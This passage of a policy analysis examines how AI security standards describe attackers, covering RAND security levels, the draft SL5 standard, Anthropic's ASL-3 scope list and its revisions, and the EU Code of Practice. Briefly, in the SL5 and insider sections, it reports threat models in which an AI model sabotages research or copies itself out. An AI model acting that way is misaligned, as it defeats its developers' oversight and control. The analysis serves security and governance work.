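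Google DeepMind argues differently about cyber attacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but judges that more security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and other adaptations could limit the damage after a theft. The recommended protection therefore doesn't cover states, though a reader who saw only "2+" might think this was because Google DeepMind judged them uninterested.

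The company explicitly aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles rather than with RAND's benchmarks. This lets it replace outdated measures, but outsiders can't use RAND's lists to check whether it has reached a level. The company may also accept a lower level if it considers its existing security adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same standard. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' low standards to justify its own. Google DeepMind, however, argues that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field follows them.

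### The draft SL5 standard

Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues, in the SL5 standard of March 2026, name a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for level 5. They reason that such a model could quickly improve its successors, so states would have strong incentives to steal it or keep rivals from having it. In RAND's terms, level 4 means planning for an operation by 100 people with $10 million, while level 5 means planning for one by 1,000 people with $1 billion. Google DeepMind itself says that theft at this stage could be catastrophic, and if so, a state would probably make it a top priority.

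The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wrote the standard. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft, version 0.1, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other controls.

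The draft copies OC5's staff, time and budget into its threat model and designs its defences against an attacker with those resources. Systems that hold the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. These systems run only code that the company has tested and signed. If buildings must be linked, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker who has sabotaged one supplier's product still has to get past the other.

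A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to hold even if every other defence fails. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes of weights out of the enclave would take about six months. The limit also hinders the company's own work, because the company must use encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

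Existing products don't yet meet the draft SL5 standard. Makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so a developer can't reach SL5 just by combining its suppliers' security claims. The draft requires screening of outside data for hidden attacks, although reliable detection is still an unsolved research problem. It also recognises that an AI model could act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions. Such a model has no salary, budget or headcount to compare with the OC definitions. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels for this kind of risk, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design them specifically for it.

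Some summaries of the standard describe attackers by identity again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the aim as withstanding "the most capable nation-state actors". The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop on AI data centres lists a talk on the standard under the phrase "Nation-State Secure". These phrases are easier to remember than a thousand people and a billion dollars, but they leave out RAND's distinction between a state's routine operations and its top priorities. The same agenda includes a talk entitled "RAND SL3 Standard", so a standard for the middle of the scale may be coming too.

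It remains unclear whether a company can reach SL5 alone. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting and monitoring. They consider this system the closest feasible private equivalent of government security clearances, but leave open whether it is enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets scored highest for importance, and is close to what the Defense Science Board recommended against attackers in its own top tiers. Detailed specifications for top-level attack tests came second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the authors disclose that they work for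 Irregular, which sells such tests. The specifications are still needed, because two companies can both report passing a test at OC4 when one hired five testers for a month and the other hired fifty for a year.

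## Anthropic's ASL-3 list of attackers in and out of scope

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to express how well it should guard a model. Anthropic wrote its own list of attackers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), voluntary rules about the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it.

Anthropic groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until May 2025, and the ASL-2 security standard aimed to stop most "opportunistic" attackers. ASL-3 applies once Anthropic can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applies to a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher. To meet that standard, set out in section 4.2, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers'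 attempts at stealing model weights".

### The list, phrase by phrase

| Attackers | In scope? | What the phrase describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | Identity (motive) |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups | Yes | Identity |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes | Identity |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Identity (employer and purpose) |
| Internal employees | Yes, apart from those excluded in a footnote | Identity |
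| State-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | Yes | Identity, technique and choice of target |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through "novel attack chains" or a compromised insider | No | Identity and choice of target, with techniques as examples |
| A small number ("~10") of non-state actors with "state-level resourcing or backing" who can develop novel attack chains using zero-days | No | Count, identity, resources and technique |
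| Insiders with access to systems that process model weights (footnote) | No | Access |
| State-compromised insiders (footnote) | No | Identity (whom they serve) |

An attack chain is a series of steps that takes an intruder from a first foothold to the target, and a novel one combines flaws or tricks that defenders haven't seen before.

The identity labels at the top of the table have no upper limit on skill or money, which makes the claim stronger than it may look. RAND's OC3 is limited to ten experienced professionals with $1 million. A criminal gang of fifty that had found its own zero-days would exceed OC3, but it would still be in scope under Anthropic's list unless it had a state's resources or backing.

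The count of about ten is harder to use because Anthropic doesn't name the groups or explain how it counted them. The number is probably an estimate, in which case any other group that reaches the same level is also out of scope. If it is a limit, the eleventh group is in scope, but nobody outside the company can tell which group that is.

Anthropic's list puts some state-sponsored programmes in scope and others out of scope. It divides them by whether they specifically target the company and whether they use a novel attack chain. Anthropic treats these as a single distinction, although an attack can have one feature without the other.

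| | Known techniques | Novel attack chain |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at many organisations | In scope | On neither side |
| Aimed at Anthropic | Out of scope, read literally | Out of scope |

If a foreign intelligence service sends a well-researched phishing email to one Anthropic engineer, the attack is out of scope because it is targeted, although the same email from a fraudster would be in scope. If the service instead hid a new exploit in a software library used by thousands of companies, including Anthropic, without singling out Anthropic, the attack would fit neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope description. The distinction between the spy and the fraudster makes little difference to the defences, since whatever stops the fraudster's email should stop the spy's. It would matter after a theft, because Anthropic could correctly classify a crude attack as out of scope. Still, this division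 is better than excluding all "state actors", because it leaves the company responsible for the routine hacking that states direct at everyone.

Anthropic's shorter descriptions of the standard leave out much of this detail. Elsewhere in version 2.2, it describes ASL-3 as protection against theft by "non-state adversaries". Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) keeps "undifferentiated attacks" by state-sponsored groups in scope but excludes all attackers at the level of advanced persistent threats. So a highly skilled criminal group without a state's resources is in scope under section 4.2 but out of scope under the report. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that its controls primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors", which would lead most readers to think such a group was covered.

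The list is also more specific than the evidence Anthropic requires of itself. To show that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to model threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits and document how partners that host its models will meet the same criteria. It expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security work and reported 5.2 per cent when it activated ASL-3. Independent testers must be "industry-renowned" and have won recognition in competitions. But the company sets no team size, budget or duration for their attacks, so an auditor could confirm that the tests took place without learning whether the testers were as capable as an organised crime group.

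### Little to gain, or impossible to stop

Anthropic excluded targeted state programmes and the ten or so other groups because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is an argument about uplift, since a state with its own weapons scientists may have little need for the model.

The Defense Science Board had a different reason for not relying on defence against its top tiers. It considered full defence impossible. An exclusion on those grounds becomes harder to justify as defences improve, but not as models become more capable. Anthropic's exclusion instead lapses when a model becomes useful to states, however hard those states are to stop.

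Anthropic built this condition into version 2.2. While upgrading a model to ASL-3, the company had to check that the model didn't need ASL-4, whose security standard would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". It had to test versions without safety training, on the assumption that somebody might steal the weights, and leave some margin for attackers who improved a stolen model in the following months. The exclusion therefore depended on a test that the model could fail. This is better than a permanent exemption, although Anthropic ran the test and judged the result.

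The two reasons also imply different things about a successful theft. If the uplift argument is right, a state that steals the weights gains little additional power to do harm, but if the only reason is that nobody can stop the state, the theft could still be catastrophic. Anthropic later admitted that no frontier developer can yet keep out states with novel methods, but that admission can't replace the uplift argument because it gives no reason to think the theft would be tolerable.

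### A state that wants something else, or passes the weights on

The uplift argument covers only the harms that Anthropic tests for. Under version 2.2, the thresholds covered weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold for them. A state that stole a model mainly to improve its hacking could therefore gain a good deal even if the model never reached a level that required protection against states.

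Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher. It would require protection against states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model in the wide gap between these thresholds might let a state run thousands of junior researchers cheaply and around the clock. Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that this could speed up developers who were hostile or less careful. Anthropic could reply that its policy concerns catastrophic harm and that a rival's faster progress isn't in itself a catastrophe, but that reply becomes weaker as the model gets closer to the upper threshold.

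The exclusion is harder to justify if a state passes the weights on. The state may not need help with weapons, but it could give the weights to a proxy, sell them or lose them to another thief. Someone with basic training, whom ASL-3 is supposed to keep from getting help, might then have the model without its filters. Anthropic pointed out that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that its weapons scenarios require. The uplift argument is based on how much the theft helps the thief, but the danger depends on everyone who ends up with the model. Google DeepMind made a similar assumption when it set its recommended level for weapons.

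A state is probably more likely to keep stolen weights than to release them. Sharing them gives away an advantage and may expose the operation, and large models need expensive hardware to run. The exclusion depends on this judgement, but Anthropic didn't argue for it in the scope clause. It came closest to doing so when it explained a change to the rules about its own staff.

### The insider footnote

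Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, committed the company to controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It therefore covered a researcher who planned to sell the weights for private gain, regardless of their level of access.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 replaced this with an exclusion of "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". This widened the exclusion considerably, because it now covered insiders who were either sophisticated or working for a state, rather than only those who were both. Anthropic measures sophistication by access to systems that process model weights, so a junior engineer who can log in to one is a "sophisticated" insider, while a skilled hacker without that access is a "basic" one.

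Measuring access makes sense because it determines how much of the attack an employee can skip, which Common Criteria's points don't account for. But the definition leaves the size of the excluded group unclear. The group includes anyone who "can request" temporary access, and Anthropic didn't publish how many people that was. It also didn't define "systems that process model weights", which could mean a few storage servers or every machine that runs Claude. An employee who can request access but currently has none meets both definitions, because a basic insider is someone without such access.

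Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. In the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3, large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the filters, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. In its scenarios for automated AI research, the main danger was that the AI would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

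The argument about numbers holds if the employee keeps the weights. If the employee publishes them, one theft gives everybody an unguarded model. The comparison with jailbreaks becomes less favourable as filters improve, because theft then accounts for more of the remaining risk. Employees are also hard to separate from the groups that remain in scope. For example, section 4.2 has no rule for a crime syndicate, which is in scope, bribing a researcher with access to the weights, who is out of scope. If the syndicate hacks the researcher's account instead, the researcher has done nothing wrong and the attack is presumably in scope, although the intruder has the same access.

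Under ASL-3, Anthropic employees who need the weights have to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and Anthropic grants access only for a limited time. These controls make theft harder for a dishonest employee as well as for someone using a stolen account, so the company's defences may be better than it claims.

Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic activated ASL-3 and released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as "a minor revision". Critics suspected that the company had found it could not meet the old wording and had lowered the requirement just in time. They acknowledged other possible explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

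The public evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that it would continue to improve its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats", so that work was evidently unfinished. On the other hand, it published its reasons and a marked-up comparison of the two versions. A company may reasonably narrow a claim it can't support, which is better than leaving a false one in place. But Anthropic had presented the standard as a condition for releasing dangerous models. If a developer can relax such a condition a week before it applies, outsiders learn less from hearing that it was met.

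### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. While version 2.2 was in force, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that model weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Since Anthropic had put corporate espionage teams in scope, it had to withstand such teams from the companies hosting its models. Habryka thought it probably couldn't if a host's executives approved the theft, because the team would have physical access to the machines.

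Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. A colleague of Clinton's instead considered Habryka's scenario out of scope because the May amendment excluded sophisticated insiders, and people with authorised access at a partner company could be insiders too. The colleague also doubted that any of the three companies had staff whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would agree to it.

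Habryka objected that the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", so readers naturally take "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the relevant systems. The other possible exclusion, for about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups, didn't seem to fit either, because someone who controls the hardware may not need a novel chain of zero-days.

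The colleague then narrowed the claim, defining a sophisticated insider as someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and was unsure why the footnote referred to systems that process them. Most people who met this narrower definition would be at Anthropic. Partner employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to use the weights were therefore in scope, and the colleague had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Habryka remained sceptical, arguing that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights. Another participant replied that Amazon had designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff couldn't read customers' data, and that an outside firm had reviewed the design.

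Habryka's reading of the text is better, since nothing in section 4.2 suggests that a rival company's executive is one of Anthropic's insiders. There is less evidence that Anthropic actually fell short. It required partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, penetration tests and approval for access. These controls should work against a rogue technician, but they are less reassuring if the partner's management orders the theft, because the same management is responsible for enforcing them.

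Neither side thought such a theft likely at the time. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Much of their argument was about how to label the people involved. If Anthropic had claimed to withstand, for example, five hardware specialists with a week's unsupervised access to a server running Claude, nobody would have needed to decide whether those specialists were insiders or corporate spies. The two sides could instead have argued about the servers, which a laboratory could have tested.

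### Version 3: small teams and a recommendation of SL4

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

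The list of attackers in and out of scope is gone, and the recommendations now state which attackers a developer's safety argument should cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps version 3.0's security wording for the three thresholds that involve theft.

| What the model can do | Whom the argument should cover | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
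| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | "Individual users and relatively small teams" | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Threat actors, including those with ample money and staff | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI | Any user or team, including those with the backing of "top-tier states", and insiders with the most access | Roughly RAND SL4, with strong internal controls |

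"Relatively small teams" describes attackers by size, so it covers five criminals and five government hackers alike. But Anthropic gives no number of people, budget or time, so a reader can't tell whether RAND's ten professionals would count. Anthropic could describe thieves as precisely as it described those who might use a model to develop new weapons, where it gave the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

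The new wording does deal better with stolen weights that are passed on. The developer has to argue that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via theft of model weights", and the phrase doesn't specify who commits the theft. If a state stole the weights and published them, small teams could benefit, so a complete argument has to cover that possibility. But the recommended precautions are only against opportunistic thieves and would hardly stop a state, so the developer would have to show separately that states are unlikely to release what they steal.

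Anthropic uses RAND's scale for more capable models, but only in its recommendations to the industry. For models that could replace rare weapons experts, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development and to pursue ambitious security research, which it reported starting by April 2026. Neither plan includes a commitment to reach SL4, though a reader who sees "RAND SL4" in Anthropic's table could easily mistake the recommendation for a security claim.

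SL4 may be too low for a model that can automate AI research, even as a recommendation. Like Google DeepMind's level 4 for such models, SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, although the phrase "top-tier states" suggests that it would.

Anthropic also allows for an exclusion that doesn't depend on capability. If a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, developers would calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by it, and members would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This is reasonable if members who stole a model would still have to follow the same safety rules, but a member willing to steal might also be willing to break those rules. After a theft, people would again need to know who the thief was to tell whether the exclusion applied.

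The coverage of insiders, by contrast, has widened since May 2025. Under the recommendation for automated research, the argument should cover malicious employees and other insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. Version 2.2 left these people out. The recommendation mentions contractors as well as employees, but still doesn't settle whether a cloud company's staff are insiders.

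Because the claims now take the form of arguments, it matters who judges them. Anthropic thinks independent third parties should eventually judge them for all relevant developers. It requires an outside review of its own risk reports if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Within Anthropic, version 3.4 requires the complete report to go to at least 200 people instead of all staff with regular clearance, partly because some of the information had become too sensitive to share more widely.

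## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws: how rules name attackers

Anthropic chose which attackers to put on its ASL-3 list and was free to drop the list in 2026, but rules can limit some of that choice. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter binds signatories that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market.

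In a statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the rules covered only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

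### The Security Goal

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory may add to these three groups but may not leave one out. In setting the goal, the signatory must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

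The glossary also defines non-state external threats as operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These actors have major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. Apart from the currency, these are the limits of RAND's OC3, the middle of its five classes of attack, though the definition doesn't mention RAND.

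The Code uses RAND's figures but also specifies who the attacker is, so its definition excludes ten government hackers with the same money and tools. The figures are upper limits, so the definition also excludes a criminal gang of fifty with €5 million. A company has to cover such attackers only if they count as "other expected threat actors".

The definition of insider threats is much broader. It covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to the organisation's sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It even includes accidental leaks, which have no attacker. The definition applies regardless of whom an insider works for, so an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service counts like any other. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated and state-compromised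 insiders, which would be hard to reconcile with this minimum. The Code's definition also depends on access rather than employment, so a cloud provider's technician who can reach the servers probably counts. Habryka and Anthropic's staff had been unable to settle whether such a technician counted under Anthropic's wording.

The Code's measures specifically against insiders are modest by comparison: background checks, training in how to recognise and report insiders, isolated environments for models, and checks for tampering with training data. A background check does little to stop a senior manager who has worked at the company for ten years. Limiting how many people have direct access to the weights and periodically testing staff integrity, which the Code calls for elsewhere, are more likely to help.

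### Attackers that a company expects but cannot stop

The Code does not define "other expected threat actors", the group that would include states. An honest company that expects an intelligence service to try to steal its weights has to include that attacker in its security goal and implement defences that meet the goal. But, as Anthropic has admitted, no frontier developer can yet do this against states with novel methods.

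The Code has companies name the attackers their defences should stop, but it has no separate place for exclusions. A company that can't stop every state operation could promise protection it can't deliver, tell the regulator that it doesn't expect states to attack, or mention states so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it has met the goal. It would be most informative to name the state operations it can stop and admit that it can't stop the rest, but a strict reader could object that the company expects the rest too.

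The Security Goal is meant to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable, which may let a company exclude state attackers from it. The company could argue, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, that a state would gain little from stealing a particular model. It would then have to show this for each of the risks the Code specifies, including weapons, large-scale cyber attacks and loss of control over a model.

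Tying the goal to the models' capabilities should make it more demanding over time, since a more capable model is worth more to a thief. The company also has to consider expected capabilities, so it can't wait for a finished model to pass a threshold. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities call for protection against which attackers, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic do so in their own recommendations.

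The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that is worse than the downloadable one at biology but better at hacking.

### How the RAND levels came and went

Two earlier drafts, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), referred directly to RAND's security levels.

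| | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | "Highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors" | "Well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries" | Non-state external threats, defined by people, time, budget and access |
| Insiders | Insider threats | Insider threats "from humans or AI systems" | Insider threats, defined by access |
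| Role of RAND's SL3 | Defences in line with the SL3 benchmark | Defences that meet at least the SL3 goal "or equivalent" | None; RAND's report is an example of relevant guidance |
| Stronger attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects state-level thieves | SL4 or equivalent required if the company reasonably foresees OC4-level adversaries | "Other expected threat actors" |
| What to protect | Unreleased weights and associated assets such as algorithmic insights | The same, with training data and code also named | Models and their physical infrastructure |

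The change from SL3 "benchmark" to SL3 "goal" matters because it lets a company depart from RAND's list of measures as long as it can stop the attackers. In December the chairs said they had specified a level because commenters wanted more concrete mitigations. In March they said commenters had found the security measures too prescriptive, so they had moved to an "outcome-based approach". They turned the required measures into illustrative examples. The final text has a required list again, but lets a company replace an item with another measure that achieves the same objective.

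*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a comment on the December draft, called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive" measures throughout the Code. In March, the chairs met that request while still defining the attacker precisely.

The March draft came closest to describing attackers purely by capability. The chairs changed "non-state" to "non-state-level", which covered a small country's modest cyber unit that the December wording had excluded only because a government employed it. They also replaced "state-level adversaries" with a reference to RAND's OC4, a capability tier that specifies a headcount and a budget. The final text went back to "non-state" and removed the OC4 condition.

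The chairs' July 2025 statement mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in general terms but does not explain why SL3 was dropped. The glossary kept RAND's figures for OC3 outsiders, so the objection may have been to tying companies to one institute's report rather than to the strength of the attacker, though this is a guess.

The final text's specific measures against theft cover model parameters (the weights) but no longer mention algorithmic insights. A signatory could therefore meet them even if a visitor stole its training methods.

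### What a signatory could write

Under the December draft, a company could have written "We implement the RAND SL3 benchmark", and an auditor could have checked RAND's list item by item. Under the March draft, it could have written "We meet the SL3 goal by equivalent means", and the auditor would have had to judge whether those means would stop ten professionals with $1 million. That judgment is harder than checking a list, but it is closer to what the public wants to know.

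METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework based on the March draft. Its summary called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for riskier models. In a version for the final Code, METR (2025) instead summarised the mitigations as robust and "designed to protect against threat actors". Readers can look up RAND SL3 to learn how strong an attacker the older wording covers, but the newer wording doesn't indicate the attacker's strength. A signatory that wrote nothing more specific would fall short of the Code, which requires it to specify the actors.

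Suppose two companies now write Security Goals under the final text:

- Company A: "Our mitigations are intended to protect against sophisticated non-state actors, malicious insiders and other relevant threats."
- Company B: "Our mitigations are intended to stop ten experienced professionals who spend six months and €1 million and start without access. They should also stop any employee, contractor or AI model with access to our systems, and outside teams of up to thirty professionals with €3 million, including those working for a government. We do not expect them to stop larger operations."

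A regulator could audit Company B's goal by hiring ten professionals, giving them the money and six months to attack, and separately asking an employee with access to try to copy a decoy file. If either attempt succeeded, the company would have missed its goal. Two failures wouldn't prove that it had met the goal, but they would give the regulator some evidence about attackers of a known size. Imitating the larger team would cost more, but the procedure would be the same.

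If the same ten professionals broke into Company A, it could say they were more sophisticated than the actors it had in mind, and nothing in its goal would contradict this. Company A could fix part of the problem by replacing "sophisticated non-state actors" with the Code's term, "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines with numbers. Its phrase "other relevant threats" would still be untestable.

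The same test is useful in the United States, where California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate frontier AI developers. If a developer tells a regulator that it can withstand "sophisticated actors", the term could mean two gifted students or a foreign intelligence service. The regulator still needs to know how many people the claim covers, how much time and money they have, and what access they start with.

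### Who sees the goal, and who checks it

Signatories describe their Security Goal in a Model Report, which they send to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. They must also explain in it how their defences meet the goal and how far those defences align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. The AI Office can therefore ask a company to compare its defences with RAND's SL3, but the company doesn't have to reach that level.

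The Code doesn't require a signatory's general risk management framework to include the Security Goal, so a company can publish a complete framework without stating one. A company's framework may also be too old to reflect the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the Code's commitments, but it uses Anthropic's from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, which both predate the Code's final text.

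Google DeepMind's "2+" level covers nearly the same groups as the first two groups in the Code's Security Goal. But it attaches no number to its "well-resourced" outsiders and has no equivalent of "other expected threat actors".

The Code leaves much of the checking to the companies. It calls for independent security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, but presumably the company is the first to judge its own expertise. It also calls for frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", without specifying the number of testers or the length of the test. A company could set a goal of stopping ten professionals working for several months, then test its defences with three people for two weeks.

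### The case for open wording

There are good reasons not to write RAND's levels into a rule. It would be odd to penalise a company for missing an item on a list that RAND says is not a compliance regime. A rule that named SL3 would also need changing if a better scale replaced RAND's. An outdated list could stay in force for some time, because the chairs recommended reviewing the Code every two years and updates don't bind signatories until they sign them.

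Flexibility also helps because companies differ. A measure that works well for a developer with its own data centres may be impossible for one that rents servers from a cloud provider. In the March draft, the chairs wanted to keep the Code "future-proof" by referring to sources that change with the technology, such as standards and official guidance.

These are mostly arguments for leaving the defences unspecified. They are weaker arguments for leaving the attackers unspecified, because a description such as "ten professionals with €1 million" doesn't depend on any particular product or building. The final Code dropped RAND's level but kept a specific outside attacker. Its drafters could have added a similar glossary entry for a hundred people with a year, €10 million and the power to intercept communications, without mentioning RAND or states.

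The chairs also said in the March draft that measures should be specific and avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms". "Non-state" looks like such a term, because it stands in for limits on money, people and access that the same definition then states. The AI Office could reduce the problem without reopening the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. It could publish a headcount, budget and level of access for the other attackers it thinks a frontier developer should expect.

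## Describing attackers who misuse an AI model through its normal interface

The ten professionals in the EU's Code of Practice start without access to their target and have to break in, whereas someone who misuses a model through its normal interface only has to open an account. That person must then get past the safeguards and do all the work that remains once the model has answered.

Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon with a model's help needs the skill to get past its safeguards, enough biology to use the answers, materials, somewhere to work, months of time, and the intention to kill people. Few people have all of these. RAND's operational capacity levels barely cover most of these requirements, because the levels are based mainly on experienced security staff, attack infrastructure and the budget for a break-in. Four invented misusers show the difficulty of applying the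 levels to this kind of attacker.

| Misuser | Skill at defeating safeguards | Knowledge of biology | Money and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who gets chatbots to break their rules for fun | High | Low | Little |
| An embittered virologist | Low | High | Little money, but a laboratory |
| A rich cult with no scientists | Low, though it can hire people | Low | Ample |
| A state weapons laboratory | Probably high | High | Ample |

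The state laboratory comes first in any ranking, but the other three have no natural order. RAND's scale would probably put the hobbyist above the virologist, who is surely more dangerous. The virologist may need only a few missing details, whereas the cult needs months of tutoring. Safeguards that let an occasional answer through but prevent long consultations would therefore stop the cult but not the virologist.

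Skill at defeating safeguards also spreads faster than laboratory skill. When someone publishes a jailbreak, the virologist and the cult can copy it the same day, but learning to grow a virus takes longer.

When AI developers describe misuse, they mostly describe the people a model would help. These descriptions appear in capability thresholds, the points at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

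### From state programmes to a well-resourced team

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower one, which called for ASL-3, covered people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one covered "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. A model could reach the upper threshold by designing new weapons for such a programme, substantially speeding up the programme's existing work or greatly lowering the technical barriers.

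Read literally, the threshold did not cover a private group with the same scientists and budget as one of these programmes. But it implied that some states could gain a good deal from a model, which contradicts the reason Anthropic gave for excluding states in its weight-theft scope clause.

Anthropic later dropped the word "state" from the threshold and, in May 2026, rewrote it again.

| Version | Whom the model helps | What the model has to do | Scale of harm |
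|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop CBRN weapons | Not stated |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significantly help them to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Potentially far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 (May 2026), kept in 3.4 (July 2026) | "A well-resourced team" | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist in the whole process from design to deployment | Potentially comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

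According to footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the team in the latest wording might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but it lacks specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic chose this team because it wanted one that was realistic for actual threat actors. The description now depends only on money and training, so it covers both a government's team and a cult's.

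Anthropic explained the May revision only briefly, writing that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, Anthropic said the change clarified what it had always meant. It argued that its reasons for judging earlier models to be below the old threshold also applied to the new one.

Critics disagreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, because a model now has to stand in for a world-leading specialist and other kinds of help no longer count. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, also concludes that Anthropic raised the threshold.

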